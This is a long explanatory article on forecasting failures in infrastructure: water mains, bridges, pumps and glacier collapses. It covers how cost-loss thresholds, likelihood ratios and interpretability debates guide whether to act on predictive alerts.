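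Past breaks are a much better guide, partly because the usual repair in Syracuse is to weld a piece of iron over the crack, which leaves the rest of the weak pipe in place. The model's list included about seven more blocks with a break than the past-breaks list did. That is a useful gain for a city that can replace so few mains, but a simple count of past breaks gave most of the improvement over chance. Both lists were so short that they missed most of the breaks. The model's list of 52 blocks included only 7% of the blocks that had a break.

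These results came from old records. In a field trial from 2016 to 2018, the city then monitored the 52 blocks the model ranked riskiest. They had 33 breaks by the end of 2017, while 52 average blocks would have had about four at the city's usual rate of about 200 breaks a year. Some blocks may have had more than one break, since some mains break repeatedly, so the 33 breaks can't be compared directly with the 62%. We also can't tell from the trial how a list based on past breaks would have done over the same two years.

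### Newer field results

A team at the University of Technology Sydney checks its forecasts for Sydney Water every quarter. UTS (2025) reports that the 20% of pipes rated riskiest account for 80% of detected failures. It also reports that about 80% of predicted locations were within 200 metres of an actual failure. That margin is so wide that the second figure means little without knowing how often random points on old mains would also be that close to a failure.

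The Japanese city of Fukuyama ranked 135,176 pipe segments before the test year began. Water Online's *Fukuyama City*, a vendor's account, reports that 90% of the year's 135 leaks were in the top 10% of segments. If each leak was on a different segment, about one in 110 of those segments leaked. Water Online's *76% Of New Leaks Fell In The Top 10% Of Pipe Segments* describes a similar test at another Japanese waterworks, which has nearly 69,000 segments.

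A major strength of both tests is that the segments were ranked before the leaks occurred. But 10% of the segments may not be 10% of the total pipe length. Laven found that a pipe's length affects its chance of breaking, and a ranking that puts long segments near the top can catch more leaks simply by covering more pipe. A buyer should ask what share of the total length the flagged segments contain, and how many of the leaks a list based on past leaks would have caught.

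Simple methods can still perform well. *Probing Hype Between Pipes* (Poudel and Surface, 2026) describes how the city of Sugar Land, Texas, tested whether machine learning, using only records that most utilities already have, improved its choice of pipes to repair. Traditional risk scores remained reliable. The test concerned sewer pipes, according to WEAT's *Using Data, Sensors, and AI in Water Utilities* (2026), so the result may not apply to water mains. In retrospective tests at several American utilities, Vishwakarma's *Risk-based Renewal Prioritization Models (RPM) for Potable Water Pipeline Infrastructure Systems* (2025) found that new models beat age-based and other simple rules. His review also found that real-world validation was limited and often internal.

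Incentives may explain some of this. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (2026) examines software that predicts which of New York State's service lines contain lead. It notes that the vendor is best placed to check a model, while the utility has little reason to pay for a check that could invalidate an inventory it has already filed. A utility that has just defended a replacement plan to its board may be similarly reluctant to check a break forecast.

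Suffolk County is paying $135,000 for two years of break-prediction software. One of its engineers told WSHU that the system will pay for itself if it prevents seven to ten breaks in a year, at $6,000 to $10,000 per repair. Those savings would roughly cover one year's share of the contract, but they don't include the cost of replacing or reinforcing the pipes, which is what prevents the breaks. UTS puts replacement at thousands of dollars a metre in Australia. At that price, replacing even ten metres would cost more than a typical Suffolk repair, so whether acting on the predictions is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the flagged pipes would have broken and how much damage they would have done.

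### How bridge monitoring works

Owners can't rank one bridge by its past collapses, so they look for changes in how it behaves. A common method uses the bridge's *natural frequencies*, the rates at which it tends to vibrate when traffic or wind disturbs it. For the simplest vibrating structure, with stiffness k and mass m:

frequency = (1 ÷ 2π) × √(k ÷ m)

A crack or a sinking support can make a bridge less stiff, which lowers the frequency. Monitoring then takes four steps.

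1. Sensors record the vibration. They are usually accelerometers fixed to the bridge, but *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) uses fibre-optic sensing.
2. Software breaks the recording down into its component frequencies and finds the peaks, which mark the natural frequencies.
3. A model trained on the healthy bridge estimates what each frequency should be at the current temperature, and the software subtracts this from the measured value.
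4. The system gives an alarm if the remaining difference is larger than normal variation can explain, preferably over several readings in a row.

The third step is essential because a bridge's stiffness also changes with the weather. Suppose a healthy bridge vibrates at 4.0 cycles a second in summer and 4.8 on a freezing morning (invented figures), and damage then lowers each frequency by 7%. On the next freezing morning, the bridge vibrates at about 4.5, which is still above the healthy summer reading, so a fixed alarm level of 3.9 would miss the damage. Correcting for temperature reveals the damage because the reading is 0.3 below the 4.8 expected in freezing weather.

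### Weather and damage on the Z24 bridge

The best-known test of this method was on the Z24, a concrete bridge over the A1 motorway between Bern and Zürich. Researchers monitored it for about a year before its demolition and damaged it on purpose near the end. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) reports air temperatures from −9°C to 36°C. The bridge's natural frequencies rose in the coldest periods, which *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) attributes to stiffening of the deck.

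*On topological data analysis for structural dynamics* (2022) reports that temperature changed the natural frequencies by about 30% and the damage changed them by about 7%. An engineer who saw only a falling frequency could therefore mistake the end of a cold spell for damage. A cold spell can also raise the frequency enough to hide a real loss of stiffness.

The correction for weather is reliable only in conditions like those in the training data. If the first year of monitoring had a mild winter, the model has to extrapolate how the bridge behaves in a hard frost, which may produce a false alarm. Resurfacing the road or replacing a bearing can also change the readings from a healthy bridge.

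An alarm that correctly detects an anomaly in a bridge doesn't predict a collapse. An engineer still has to find out where the bridge has changed, why, and how much strength it has left.

### Why there are so few failures to test on

Bridges rarely collapse, and owners close or repair them when they see serious damage. Researchers therefore have to test damage detectors on computer simulations, laboratory models or structures awaiting demolition. *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning for Structural Health Monitoring using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes seven kinds of damage on the Z24 bridge, recorded in the month before its demolition. A detector that does well on the Z24 has passed a test on one bridge, where the researchers already knew when the damage occurred.

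The Z24 data also have a weakness that Wu and Keogh found in other test data. All the damage came at the end, so a detector that learned only to flag the last few weeks would look excellent.

Good maintenance also leaves fewer failures on record. Rudin and colleagues note that Con Edison closely monitored its transformers and replaced them at any sign of trouble. Nobody can be sure which of the replaced transformers would have failed. If the training data labels them all as healthy, the software will learn that the warning signs were harmless, and labeling them all as failures will make it overestimate the danger.

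### Remaining useful life

A *remaining-useful-life* estimate forecasts how long a machine can keep working before it fails or reaches an agreed limit. One simple method tracks a sign of wear and projects it forward. If the sign grows by a constant percentage each day:

remaining life = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ current level)

Suppose a pump's vibration is 2 millimetres a second, the limit is 8, and the vibration doubles every ten days. It has to double twice to reach the limit, so the estimated remaining life is 20 days. If the true doubling time could be anywhere from 7 to 15 days, the remaining life could be 14 to 30 days. A maintenance planner needs that range, because a planner given only the 20-day estimate might assume the pump is safe for another two weeks.

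Laboratory data make such estimates look easier than they are. Technicians may obtain complete histories by running new bearings under a steady, heavy load until they fail. Each test has a known start and end, and often only one kind of damage. A pump at a waterworks stops and starts, handles changing loads and has parts from several repairs. Its sensor may have been installed halfway through its life, and staff will probably replace the bearing before it fails.

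Early replacements still provide some information. If a crew removed a working cable after 40 years, it would have lasted longer than that, but nobody knows how much longer. Statisticians call such a record *censored*. Counting the removal as a failure would make cables seem shorter-lived than they are. When Con Edison estimated the lives of old paper-insulated cables in Queens, it used a method that treats the age at removal as a minimum lifetime.

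The model still underestimated outage rates on the worst feeders because it ignored the raised risk of failure that lasted about six weeks after a repair. An operator should therefore be wary of an estimate that returns to "as new" as soon as a repair is finished. The model also struggled with the best feeders, since many had too few failures in three years to estimate a rate. Cloud companies can forecast hard drive failures more easily because they run many similar drives and see plenty of them fail.

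### Days of warning at Blatten

In May 2025, the mountainside above the Swiss village of Blatten began to give way. *2025 Blatten glacier collapse* reports that rock on the Kleines Nesthorn peak moved 17 metres in the three days before the evacuation, and that geologists feared a collapse within hours. Evacuations began on 17 May, and nearly all residents had left by 19 May, according to The Watchers' *Rapid glacier movement and landslides at Birch Glacier force evacuation* (2025).

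The collapse came on 28 May, nine days later. In the meantime, rockfalls piled about 4 million cubic metres of debris onto the Birch Glacier below the peak (Jacquemart, Brondex and colleagues, 2026, *Reconstructing the 2025 Nesthorn-Birchgletscher hazard cascade*). The glacier's speed doubled overnight between 23 and 24 May. In *Monitoring Kleines Nesthorn, Lötschental* (2026), Geoprevent, which installed the radar and a camera, reports estimated speeds of more than 10 metres a day in the last 26 hours. The whole glacier then gave way. More than 9 million cubic metres of rock and ice came down, destroying most of the village and killing one person.

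A slope that keeps speeding up may be close to failure, whereas a steady creep can continue for years. One common way to estimate the date of failure is to plot one divided by the speed against time. If a slope moves 1.00, 1.25 and 1.67 metres on three successive days, the inverses are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. A straight line through them reaches zero three days after the last measurement, when the speed would in theory become infinite. The estimate fails if the slope stabilises or if a storm speeds it up further.

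At Blatten, the experts were right about the danger but not about exactly when disaster would strike. They had feared a rock collapse, but the failure of the overloaded glacier destroyed the village. Evacuating everyone still worked because it protected people from either event and didn't depend on an exact time. A plan to leave at the last moment would have needed a much better forecast.

The early start mattered as much as the instruments. Geoprevent's radar arrived only on 19 May, so the first evacuation order must have relied on other observations. WSL's *What glacier researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier* credits systematic surveillance and the precautionary evacuation with largely preventing a tragedy like the 2002 glacier collapse in the Russian Caucasus, which killed 125 people. Blatten had not been a risk area on the canton's hazard map, which covers places with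 at least a one-in-300-year danger. Live measurements were therefore more useful than the long-term map. But one success isn't enough to estimate how often a similar acceleration subsides, so it can't provide a false-alarm ratio for the next village.

### Signals found after a collapse

Satellites can also measure small movements by comparing radar reflections from successive passes. After the Morandi bridge in Genoa collapsed in 2018 and a mine-waste dam at Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019, researchers searched archived radar images and reported that each structure had moved before it failed. Nobody had issued a forecast from those signals, so claims that satellites "foretold" the disasters are overstated.

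Anyone searching an archive after a collapse already knows which structure failed and when. They can choose the points on the structure, the starting date and the smoothing method that make the movement clearest. If an analyst checks 100 independent points, and measurement error alone gives each a 1% chance of seeming to accelerate, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so.

The archive also has to include the structures that are still standing. Suppose 2% of 10,000 sound dams show the same kind of movement in a year, perhaps because they are settling, and one further dam shows it and then fails. An alert based on that movement would have flagged 201 dams, and only one in 201 would have failed. A study of the failed dam alone would report a perfect record. (These numbers are invented, but the real ones are what an owner would need before evacuating the valley below.)

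Information from after the event can also get into the data unnoticed. Rudin and colleagues found that some of their models made perfect predictions because errors in recorded times made the consequences of an outage seem to come before it. In the manhole data, a high share of neutral cables often meant that a crew had already replaced cables after a serious event, so it was evidence of a past event rather than a warning of a future one.

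A signal discovered this way can still be worth following up. The next step is to apply the same alert rule to every similar dam in the archive and count how many standing dams it flags. If the number is manageable, engineers can test the rule on new images.

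## Deciding when a probability is high enough to act on

Suppose a dam owner has made that count and knows that one alert in 201 comes before a failure. Whether a 0.5% chance justifies evacuating a valley depends on what the evacuation would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Doctors face the same problem. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that they may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

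### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of acting, which the user pays whether or not the event happens. Let L be the loss if the event happens and nobody has acted. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so acting is cheaper when C is less than pL:

act when p > C ÷ L

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this rule in weather forecasting back to the early twentieth century. Thornes (2002), in *The Quality and Value of Road Weather Forecasts*, applies it to a local authority that pays £20,000 to salt its roads for a night and loses £160,000 if it leaves icy roads unsalted. The threshold is the ratio of these amounts, 12.5%, so the authority should salt even if seven in eight such nights turn out free of ice. Richardson lists lower ratios for other decisions, including 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for protecting orchards and 1% to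 12% for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. Acting on alerts can therefore be sensible even when most of them are false.

Computer-security teams often write the rule in terms of errors. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) sets the threshold at the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. This is the same rule, because the cost of a miss here is the extra loss compared with having acted, L − C.

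### Actions that only partly work

Most protective actions prevent only a share e of the loss, so the user should compare the cost with eL:

act when p > C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose inspecting a pump costs $2,000, a failure costs $200,000, and an inspection has a 60% chance of preventing an impending failure. Inspecting is then worth the money when the probability of failure is above 2,000 ÷ (0.6 × 200,000), or about 1.7%.

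Suppose the monitoring software gives a 3% chance of failure. The expected saving seems to be 0.03 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $3,600, well above the $2,000 cost of an inspection. But if pumps with that score actually fail only 1% of the time, the expected saving is $1,200 and each inspection loses $800 on average.

The rule therefore can't use an uncalibrated score or a relative rating such as Ohio's Road Risk Score until someone has calibrated it.

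Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the rule on a standard set of network-attack data and report that it cut the cost of errors by orders of magnitude. However, they compared calibrated scores at a threshold of about 9% with raw scores at a threshold of 70%, so much of the gain may have come from the lower threshold rather than the calibration.

The other numbers may be wrong too, especially e, which few organisations measure. If the inspection prevents only 30% of failures, the threshold doubles to 3.3%. The loss can also change with the probability. A hard frost makes a burst main more likely and may make it more expensive, because repair crews are busy and homes need heating. The owner should therefore use the loss expected on that night rather than the yearly average. *The threshold model revisited*, a paper on the medical version of the rule, treats linked probabilities and consequences as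 a separate case.

### A cheap first check

A simpler check, such as a phone call or a look at a camera, is often possible before a full response. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer worked out when to test a patient before deciding on treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews their method, which replaces the single threshold with two. A test can change the decision only when the probability lies between them, because below the lower threshold even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, and above the upper one even a negative result wouldn't justify withholding it.

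Suppose an operator can check the pump remotely for k = $100. The check detects a share s = 90% of the pumps that are about to fail and wrongly raises concern about f = 10% of the sound ones. The operator sends an inspector only if the check is positive. Compared with ignoring the alert, the average gain is:

gain from checking first = p × s × (eL − C) − (1 − p) × f × C − k

The table compares this with inspecting at once, for several true chances of failure.

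| Chance of failure | Gain from ignoring | Gain from checking first | Gain from inspecting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | −$194 | −$1,880 |
| 1% | 0 | $764 | −$800 |
| 3% | 0 | $2,892 | $1,600 |
| 20% | 0 | $20,980 | $22,000 |

Checking first is the best choice when the probability of failure is between about 0.3% and 12.5%. The 1% alert, which didn't justify an inspection, is therefore worth checking. Above 12.5%, the operator should skip the check and inspect directly, because the failures the check would miss cost more than the needless inspections it would prevent.

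The amount worth spending on a check is also limited. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* recommends examining a structure when the expected value of perfect information exceeds the cost of the examination. For the pump with a 1% chance of failure, a check that was never wrong would save an average of $1,180, which is 1% of the $118,000 net benefit of a well-timed inspection. A check that costs more than this would lose money on average. A check also has no value if the operator would do the same thing whatever the result.

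The 90% and 10% figures must hold for pumps that have already set off an alert. The check has to use evidence other than the sensor that triggered the alert, because rereading a faulty sensor will usually produce the same result and add no information.

Urgency lowers both the probability at which testing becomes useful and the probability at which clinicians treat without testing. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study that estimated these thresholds from clinicians' decisions in hypothetical cases of possible tuberculosis in patients with HIV. A rapid genetic test was useful between probabilities of 8.2% and 97% for stable hospital patients, and between 0.08% and 23% for unstable ones. At probabilities between 23% and 97%, clinicians would therefore have tested a stable patient but treated an unstable one without testing.

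### Waiting for more data

Waiting for another reading is like running a check, except that it uses up lead time instead of money. Suppose the operator can take a second vibration reading in an hour, free of charge, that is as accurate as the remote check. With a 3% chance of failure, inspecting now is worth $1,600. The value of waiting depends on how much of the loss an inspector could still prevent an hour later, given that the pump might fail before then.

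| Share of loss still preventable after waiting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 60% | $2,992 |
| 40% | $1,912 |
| 30% | $1,372 |
| 10% | $292 |

Waiting is better as long as at least 34% of the loss remains preventable. If the chance of failure is 10%, the break-even share rises to 58%, so the operator should wait only if the delay does almost no harm. Once no usable time is left, waiting amounts to deciding not to act, so staff should work out the latest decision time beforehand.

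Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, show the trade-off between catching events and avoiding false alarms in records from Korean expressways. Their model estimated every half-hour how likely ice was to form within six hours. One version, which issued an alert after a single high estimate, caught 70% of icing events with a median lead time of 229 minutes and gave 2.14 false alarms per station per day. A version that required two high estimates in a row gave 1.47 false alarms, but caught only 55% of events and had a lead time of 208 minutes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting for a second estimate, because a higher threshold for a single estimate would also have reduced both false alarms and detections.

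Adding temperature and humidity data from the surrounding area reduced false alarms more than a second reading did, cutting them from 3.57 to 1.17 per station per day with detection held at 80%. The median lead time fell from 246 to 203 minutes, which should still be enough to send out a gritting lorry in most places.

### Ranking alerts when crews are limited

The rule treats each alert separately, so it may recommend more inspections than the crews can carry out. The owner then has to rank the alerts, and ranking by probability can give the wrong order. In this invented example, each visit costs $2,000.

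| Alert | Chance of failure | Loss a visit could prevent (eL) | Expected saving | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden pump | 30% | $12,000 | $3,600 | $1,600 |
| School boiler | 10% | $45,000 | $4,500 | $2,500 |
| Hospital water main | 4% | $150,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |

With time for only one visit, the crew should go to the water main, although it is the least likely of the three to fail. If they ranked the three by probability, they would go to the garden pump.

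Jobs also take different amounts of time. If the main takes four hours and the others two hours each, a crew with a four-hour shift would gain slightly more by visiting the boiler and the pump (a combined benefit of $4,100) than by visiting the main. Ranking jobs by net benefit per crew-hour is a good start, but the owner should also check which combination fits into the shift.

Limited capacity raises the probability needed to justify acting on an alert, because sending a crew there can mean giving up a visit elsewhere. If that other visit is worth $2,500, the $2,500 is part of the cost of responding.

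### Why one forecast helps one user and not another

*Relative economic value* measures how much of the benefit of a perfect forecast a user gets from a real one. Richardson defines it as:

value = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) ÷ (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

The cost without a forecast is the lower of the cost of always acting and the cost of never acting. A value of 1 means the forecast is perfect, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means following it costs more than ignoring it.

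The system in the base-rate example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the event occurs in one period out of 1,000. Its value is 0.85 for a user whose C/L is 0.1%, 0.40 at a C/L of 1%, and −1.7 at 5%. Only 1.8% of its alerts are right, so a user with a threshold above 1.8% should ignore them all. When it gives no alert, the chance of an event is still about one in 9,500, so a user with a threshold below that should take precautions all the time. The system helps only users with thresholds between those limits, because only their best action depends on whether it gives an alert.

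*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that a forecast's value is always highest for a user whose cost-loss ratio (C/L) equals the base rate. If a vendor quotes only the maximum value, that figure therefore applies to the customers who benefit most.

Thornes gives an example from a site on the M62 motorway in England. In the winter of 1995/96, the Met Office's frost forecasts there were right on 67 of 77 cold nights, with six false alarms and four missed frosts. At £20,000 for each night of salting and £160,000 for each untreated frost, following the forecasts would have cost £1.34 million. Salting on all 77 nights would have cost £1.54 million, and following perfect forecasts would have cost £0.66 million. The forecasts' relative value was therefore only 0.23, although 87% of them were right.

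The value is low because frost followed four of the 42 forecasts of no frost, or 9.5%. That is only just below the 12.5% threshold, so a forecast of no frost barely justified leaving the roads unsalted. If an untreated frost had cost £250,000, the threshold would have been 8%, and the authority would have done better to salt every night.

Thornes also lists values for other ratios, but he always compares the forecasts with salting every night, even where never salting would be cheaper. At a C/L of 0.8 he gives a value of 0.84, but comparing the forecasts with never salting gives about 0.15.

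Probabilities help more users than yes-or-no forecasts do, because each user can choose a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single AI forecast with an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that together give a probability. For unusually high temperatures one day ahead, the single forecast had value for users with a C/L between 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for those between 0.01 and 0.71. The ensemble's peak value for unusually high or low temperatures fell from about 0.7 at one day to less than 0.3 at ten days, so the forecasts that leave the most time to act are the least reliable for deciding whether to act.

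A forecast with a low skill score can still be useful to some users. Richardson gives the example of heavy-rain forecasts with a Brier skill score of only 0.06 but a peak value of about 0.6. The Brier skill score is the average value for users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios, and most of them benefit little from forecasts of a rare event, though users with a low ratio may benefit a great deal.

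Published values can still be too high, because evaluators often choose the best threshold after seeing the results. CAWCR warns that a user may get less value in practice if conditions change or if the sample used to choose the threshold was too small.

### Losses and costs that don't fit the rule

The rule minimises average cost over many decisions, so it may not suit someone who can't survive one bad outcome. A small utility that would go bankrupt after losing $200,000 might reasonably inspect its pumps at a 0.5% chance of failure, even though this costs more on average. Richardson allows for such caution by replacing money with *utility*, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the user. The threshold is then the probability at which the user judges paying for protection and risking the loss to be equally good.

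The loss from a catastrophe may be too uncertain for the rule to show whether to act. Suppose evacuating the valley below the dam costs $1 million. The threshold is 1% if evacuation would prevent $100 million of harm in a failure, and 0.05% if it would prevent $2 billion. The alert's 0.5% probability lies between the two, so the decision depends on which figure the owner believes. That probability may also be estimated from very few failures. It makes sense to look for a cheaper step that is worthwhile under either figure, such as sending an engineer to the dam or moving the people who would need the most time to leave.

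Both acting and failing to act can cause irreversible harm. A delayed evacuation can kill people, and so can an armed response to a false alarm. A reversible action is usually a better first step than an irreversible one with the same purpose, even if it is somewhat less effective.

The rule can also leave out costs to other people. Suppose a roadside search takes $50 of police time and finding contraband is worth $5,000 to the agency (invented figures). Counting only its own costs, the agency would search at a 1% chance of finding contraband, when 99 in 100 drivers searched would have none. If each search also costs the driver $450 in lost time and distress, the threshold rises to 10%. The driver's costs may be higher than that. In Kingsville, the truck's owner put his legal costs from one stop at $20,000. Even if the agency counts drivers' costs, the result isn't fair if it repeatedly searches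 the same people for the benefit of others.

People also disagree about what a life or a wrongful stop is worth. In tuberculosis studies, calculated thresholds for treatment were around 2% to 3%, according to de Rooij and colleagues, but most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%, possibly because they consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. In a small Rwandan study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the physicians' 52.5%. The physicians may be making a mistake, or the calculation may leave out something that matters to them.

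Working backwards from a threshold to the trade-off it implies at least makes the disagreement explicit. A threshold of 25% means that one unnecessary treatment is a third as bad as one untreated case, while 2.5% means that it is a thirty-ninth as bad. A police force that searches cars at a 10% chance of finding contraband is treating one find as worth nine fruitless searches. People who can't agree on how bad a fruitless search is may still be able to say whether nine are too many for one find.

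### Fixed false-alarm limits

Many organisations avoid these valuations, including putting a price on a life, by setting a limit on false alarms, such as one per shift. A limit is easy to check, and it reduces the risk that operators will stop responding after too many false alarms.

But a limit still implies a price for a miss. Lowering detection from 80% to 70% in Yi and Seo's six-hour forecasts cut false alarms from 3.57 to 2.14 per station per day. Their stations recorded about one icing event every two weeks of winter operation, so each additional missed event came with roughly 200 fewer false alarms. A limit of 2.5 a day would make sense only if missing an icing event were less costly than those 200 false alarms. (Yi and Seo counted every half-hour of a false alert separately, so 200 false alarms would mean far fewer needless trips.)

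A fixed limit also stays the same however dangerous conditions are. On a night when ice is forming across a whole region, it may be worth accepting more false alarms to detect more of the ice.

Accuracy targets have a similar problem. British guidance called for frost forecasts to be 86% correct on cold nights. On the M62, a forecaster could have met that target with either ten false alarms and no misses or ten misses and no false alarms. At Thornes's prices, the first winter would have cost £0.86 million and the second £2.06 million.

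### A sample table of alert levels

A written table saves the person on duty from working out thresholds during an alert. This one uses the pump example and a calibrated probability.

| Level | Trigger | Action | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Chance of failure below 0.3%, or below 1.7% with no time left for a worthwhile check | Log the alert and what happens afterwards | Reliability engineer, at the monthly review |
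| Check | 0.3% to 12.5%, with time for a worthwhile check | Make the remote check before the latest decision time, and send an inspector if it is positive | Control-room operator |
| Inspect | Above 12.5%, or above 1.7% with no time left for a worthwhile check | Send an inspector at once | Shift supervisor, or the operator if the supervisor doesn't answer |
| Emergency | Failure has begun, or is too close for an inspection | Carry out the agreed shutdown, automatically if a person would be too slow | Control-room operator, with the operations manager's written authority |
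| Too few crews | More inspections due than crews can do | Rank the jobs by net benefit per crew-hour | Shift supervisor |

The operations manager should approve the costs, the loss and the 60% figure behind these thresholds, and have the reliability engineer recalculate the thresholds when any of those figures changes. For example, if the inspection price doubled to $4,000 and nothing else changed, checking first would be the best choice for probabilities from about 0.5% to 23%.

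## Acting on an alert that gives no reasons

Following the pump table, the operator sends an inspector whenever the chance of failure is above 12.5%, even if nobody knows why the software gave that figure. People who study high-stakes decisions disagree about whether the software's good track record is enough to justify this.

### A proven record or a readable model

The case for acting on unexplained alerts comes mostly from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because removing more tissue seemed likely to stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, hospitals should choose a diagnostic system by testing its accuracy against the alternatives,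 and a hospital that rejects the most accurate system because nobody can explain it will miss more disease. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that preferring explainable systems may be a "lethal prejudice".

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for *interpretable* models, which are simple or structured enough for a person to follow how they reach a result. When Rudin worked on Con Edison's forecasts, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the results helped much more, because the team could then find and correct faulty data and false assumptions. Rudin also reports that COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested after release, is only as accurate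 as three rules based on age and number of past crimes.

A system's track record supports acting on its unexplained alerts only if the record covers the same kind of decision, made under conditions like today's, and the results are compared with what staff would otherwise have done. Rudin's argument for using a readable model instead holds only if that model is about as accurate as the opaque one and people can use it to catch mistakes.

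For many alerts, a readable model would probably predict almost as well as an opaque one. In Syracuse, a simple count of past breaks did nearly as well as the best machine-learning model, and a more careful readable model might have narrowed the gap. This is harder with camera systems. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition and that interpretability is more difficult to define for images, but thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

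### When conditions have changed

An accurate record can mislead. In a well-known medical example, a neural network learned from hospital data that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network's predictions to decide who could go home, it would have taken away the intensive care that made those predictions correct.

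The same thing could happen at a pumping station that rarely fails because a mechanic visits every week. Software trained on its history would rate the station as safe, and a manager might then cancel the visits. The software's accuracy record could still be correct, because nobody had tested the software for that decision. A record therefore justifies much less than a high accuracy figure suggests.

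Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to use the system differently. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin cites pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. A model's record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how it will perform in heavy smoke.

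A drop in a system's accuracy can take a long time to show up in its record. Suppose 20% of a station's alerts have been right, and a new sensor cuts that to 5%. Engineers relying on the record might need to see 14 false alarms in a row before suspecting a change, since a run that long has about a 4% chance at the old rate. With one alert a week, that would take more than three months. An engineer who could see that the model relied heavily on the replaced sensor might suspect a problem on the first day. Reasons are therefore most useful where events are rare and conditions change often, and less useful for something like hard drives, where the results come back quickly.

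Kott, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020), in *Cybertrust*, take a middle position. They think forcing a system to explain itself could limit it to methods people already understand. They would have the system state its confidence and let users change the inputs to see how the output responds. For example, an operator could test a flood alert by lowering the rainfall figure. If the alert stays the same with no rain at all, something is probably wrong. Kott and colleagues also warn that people may use a system outside the conditions it was designed for because they have no alternative.

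### Treating the alert as evidence

An operator without reasons can still work out how far an alert should change the probability. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more often the alert appears when the event is real than when it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a district has a burst water main on 1% of nights. The water company's software gives an alert on 80% of nights with a burst and 4% of nights without one, so the likelihood ratio is 20. An alert therefore raises the odds of a burst from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 20 ÷ 119, or about 17%.

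The company can then send a crew to listen for leaks at the hydrants. Suppose that, on nights with an alert, the crew hears a leak 90% of the time when there is a burst and 9% of the time when there isn't. Hearing a leak multiplies the odds of a burst by 10, to 200:99, which is a probability of about 67%. Hearing nothing instead multiplies the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.11, which lowers the probability to 2.2%.

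A quick look from a passing van might provide equally strong evidence of a burst when the driver sees water on the road, but be much less useful when the driver sees none. If the driver sees water in 20% of cases with a burst and 2% of cases without one, a sighting also multiplies the odds of a burst by 10.

| Check after the alert | Chance of a burst if the check finds something | Chance of a burst if it finds nothing |
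|---|---|---|
| Crew listens at the hydrants | 67% | 2.2% |
| Driver looks from a van | 67% | 14% |

(All the figures in this example are invented. A real company would take them from its own log of alerts and checks.)

### Evidence the system has already used

Before sending anyone, the operator might open the pressure chart and see a sharp drop. If the software gave the alert because of that drop, the alert already accounts for it, and the estimated chance of a burst should stay at 17%. Counting the drop as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would wrongly raise the estimate to 67%. The chart is still worth opening, because it may show that the gauge has frozen or that the drop began when a crew opened a valve.

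Double counting is harder to spot when two sources look separate. Two vendors' alerts may come from the same sensor feed. A second officer who repeats a Border Patrol tip hasn't confirmed it. An operator who raises a crash score because it is snowing may not know that the score already accounts for the snow.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the system uses information it doesn't. Rudin's example is COMPAS, which doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges have to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A list of the system's inputs would prevent much of this confusion, even if the company kept the formula secret. When two pieces of evidence partly overlap, the likelihood ratio for the second has to come from cases where the first was already present. This is why the hydrant figures above apply only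 to nights with an alert.

### What the operator should do, in order

1. **Check the sensors and recent changes.** Find out whether the readings are plausible, whether a crew is working at the site and whether anybody has updated the software. Check data that people typed in, too. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if typists make mistakes in 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

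2. **Look up the record for this type of alert.** Use alerts from the same site since the last major change if there are enough of them. The log should include the causes that crews found. If eight of the last ten alerts came from a stuck valve, the operator has a likely reason even though the software gave none.

3. **Look for evidence the system didn't use.** Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, report that computer-security analysts compare an alert with logs from firewalls and other tools, and consider how important the affected machine is.

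4. **Choose an action that suits several causes and can be reversed.** Security analysts isolate an affected computer before they work out how the attacker got in. Isolation helps against both malicious software and a stolen password, and someone can reconnect the computer later. It still has a cost, which has to pass the cost-loss test. Kott and colleagues warn that shutting down an application to stop an attack might endanger the operation that depends on it.

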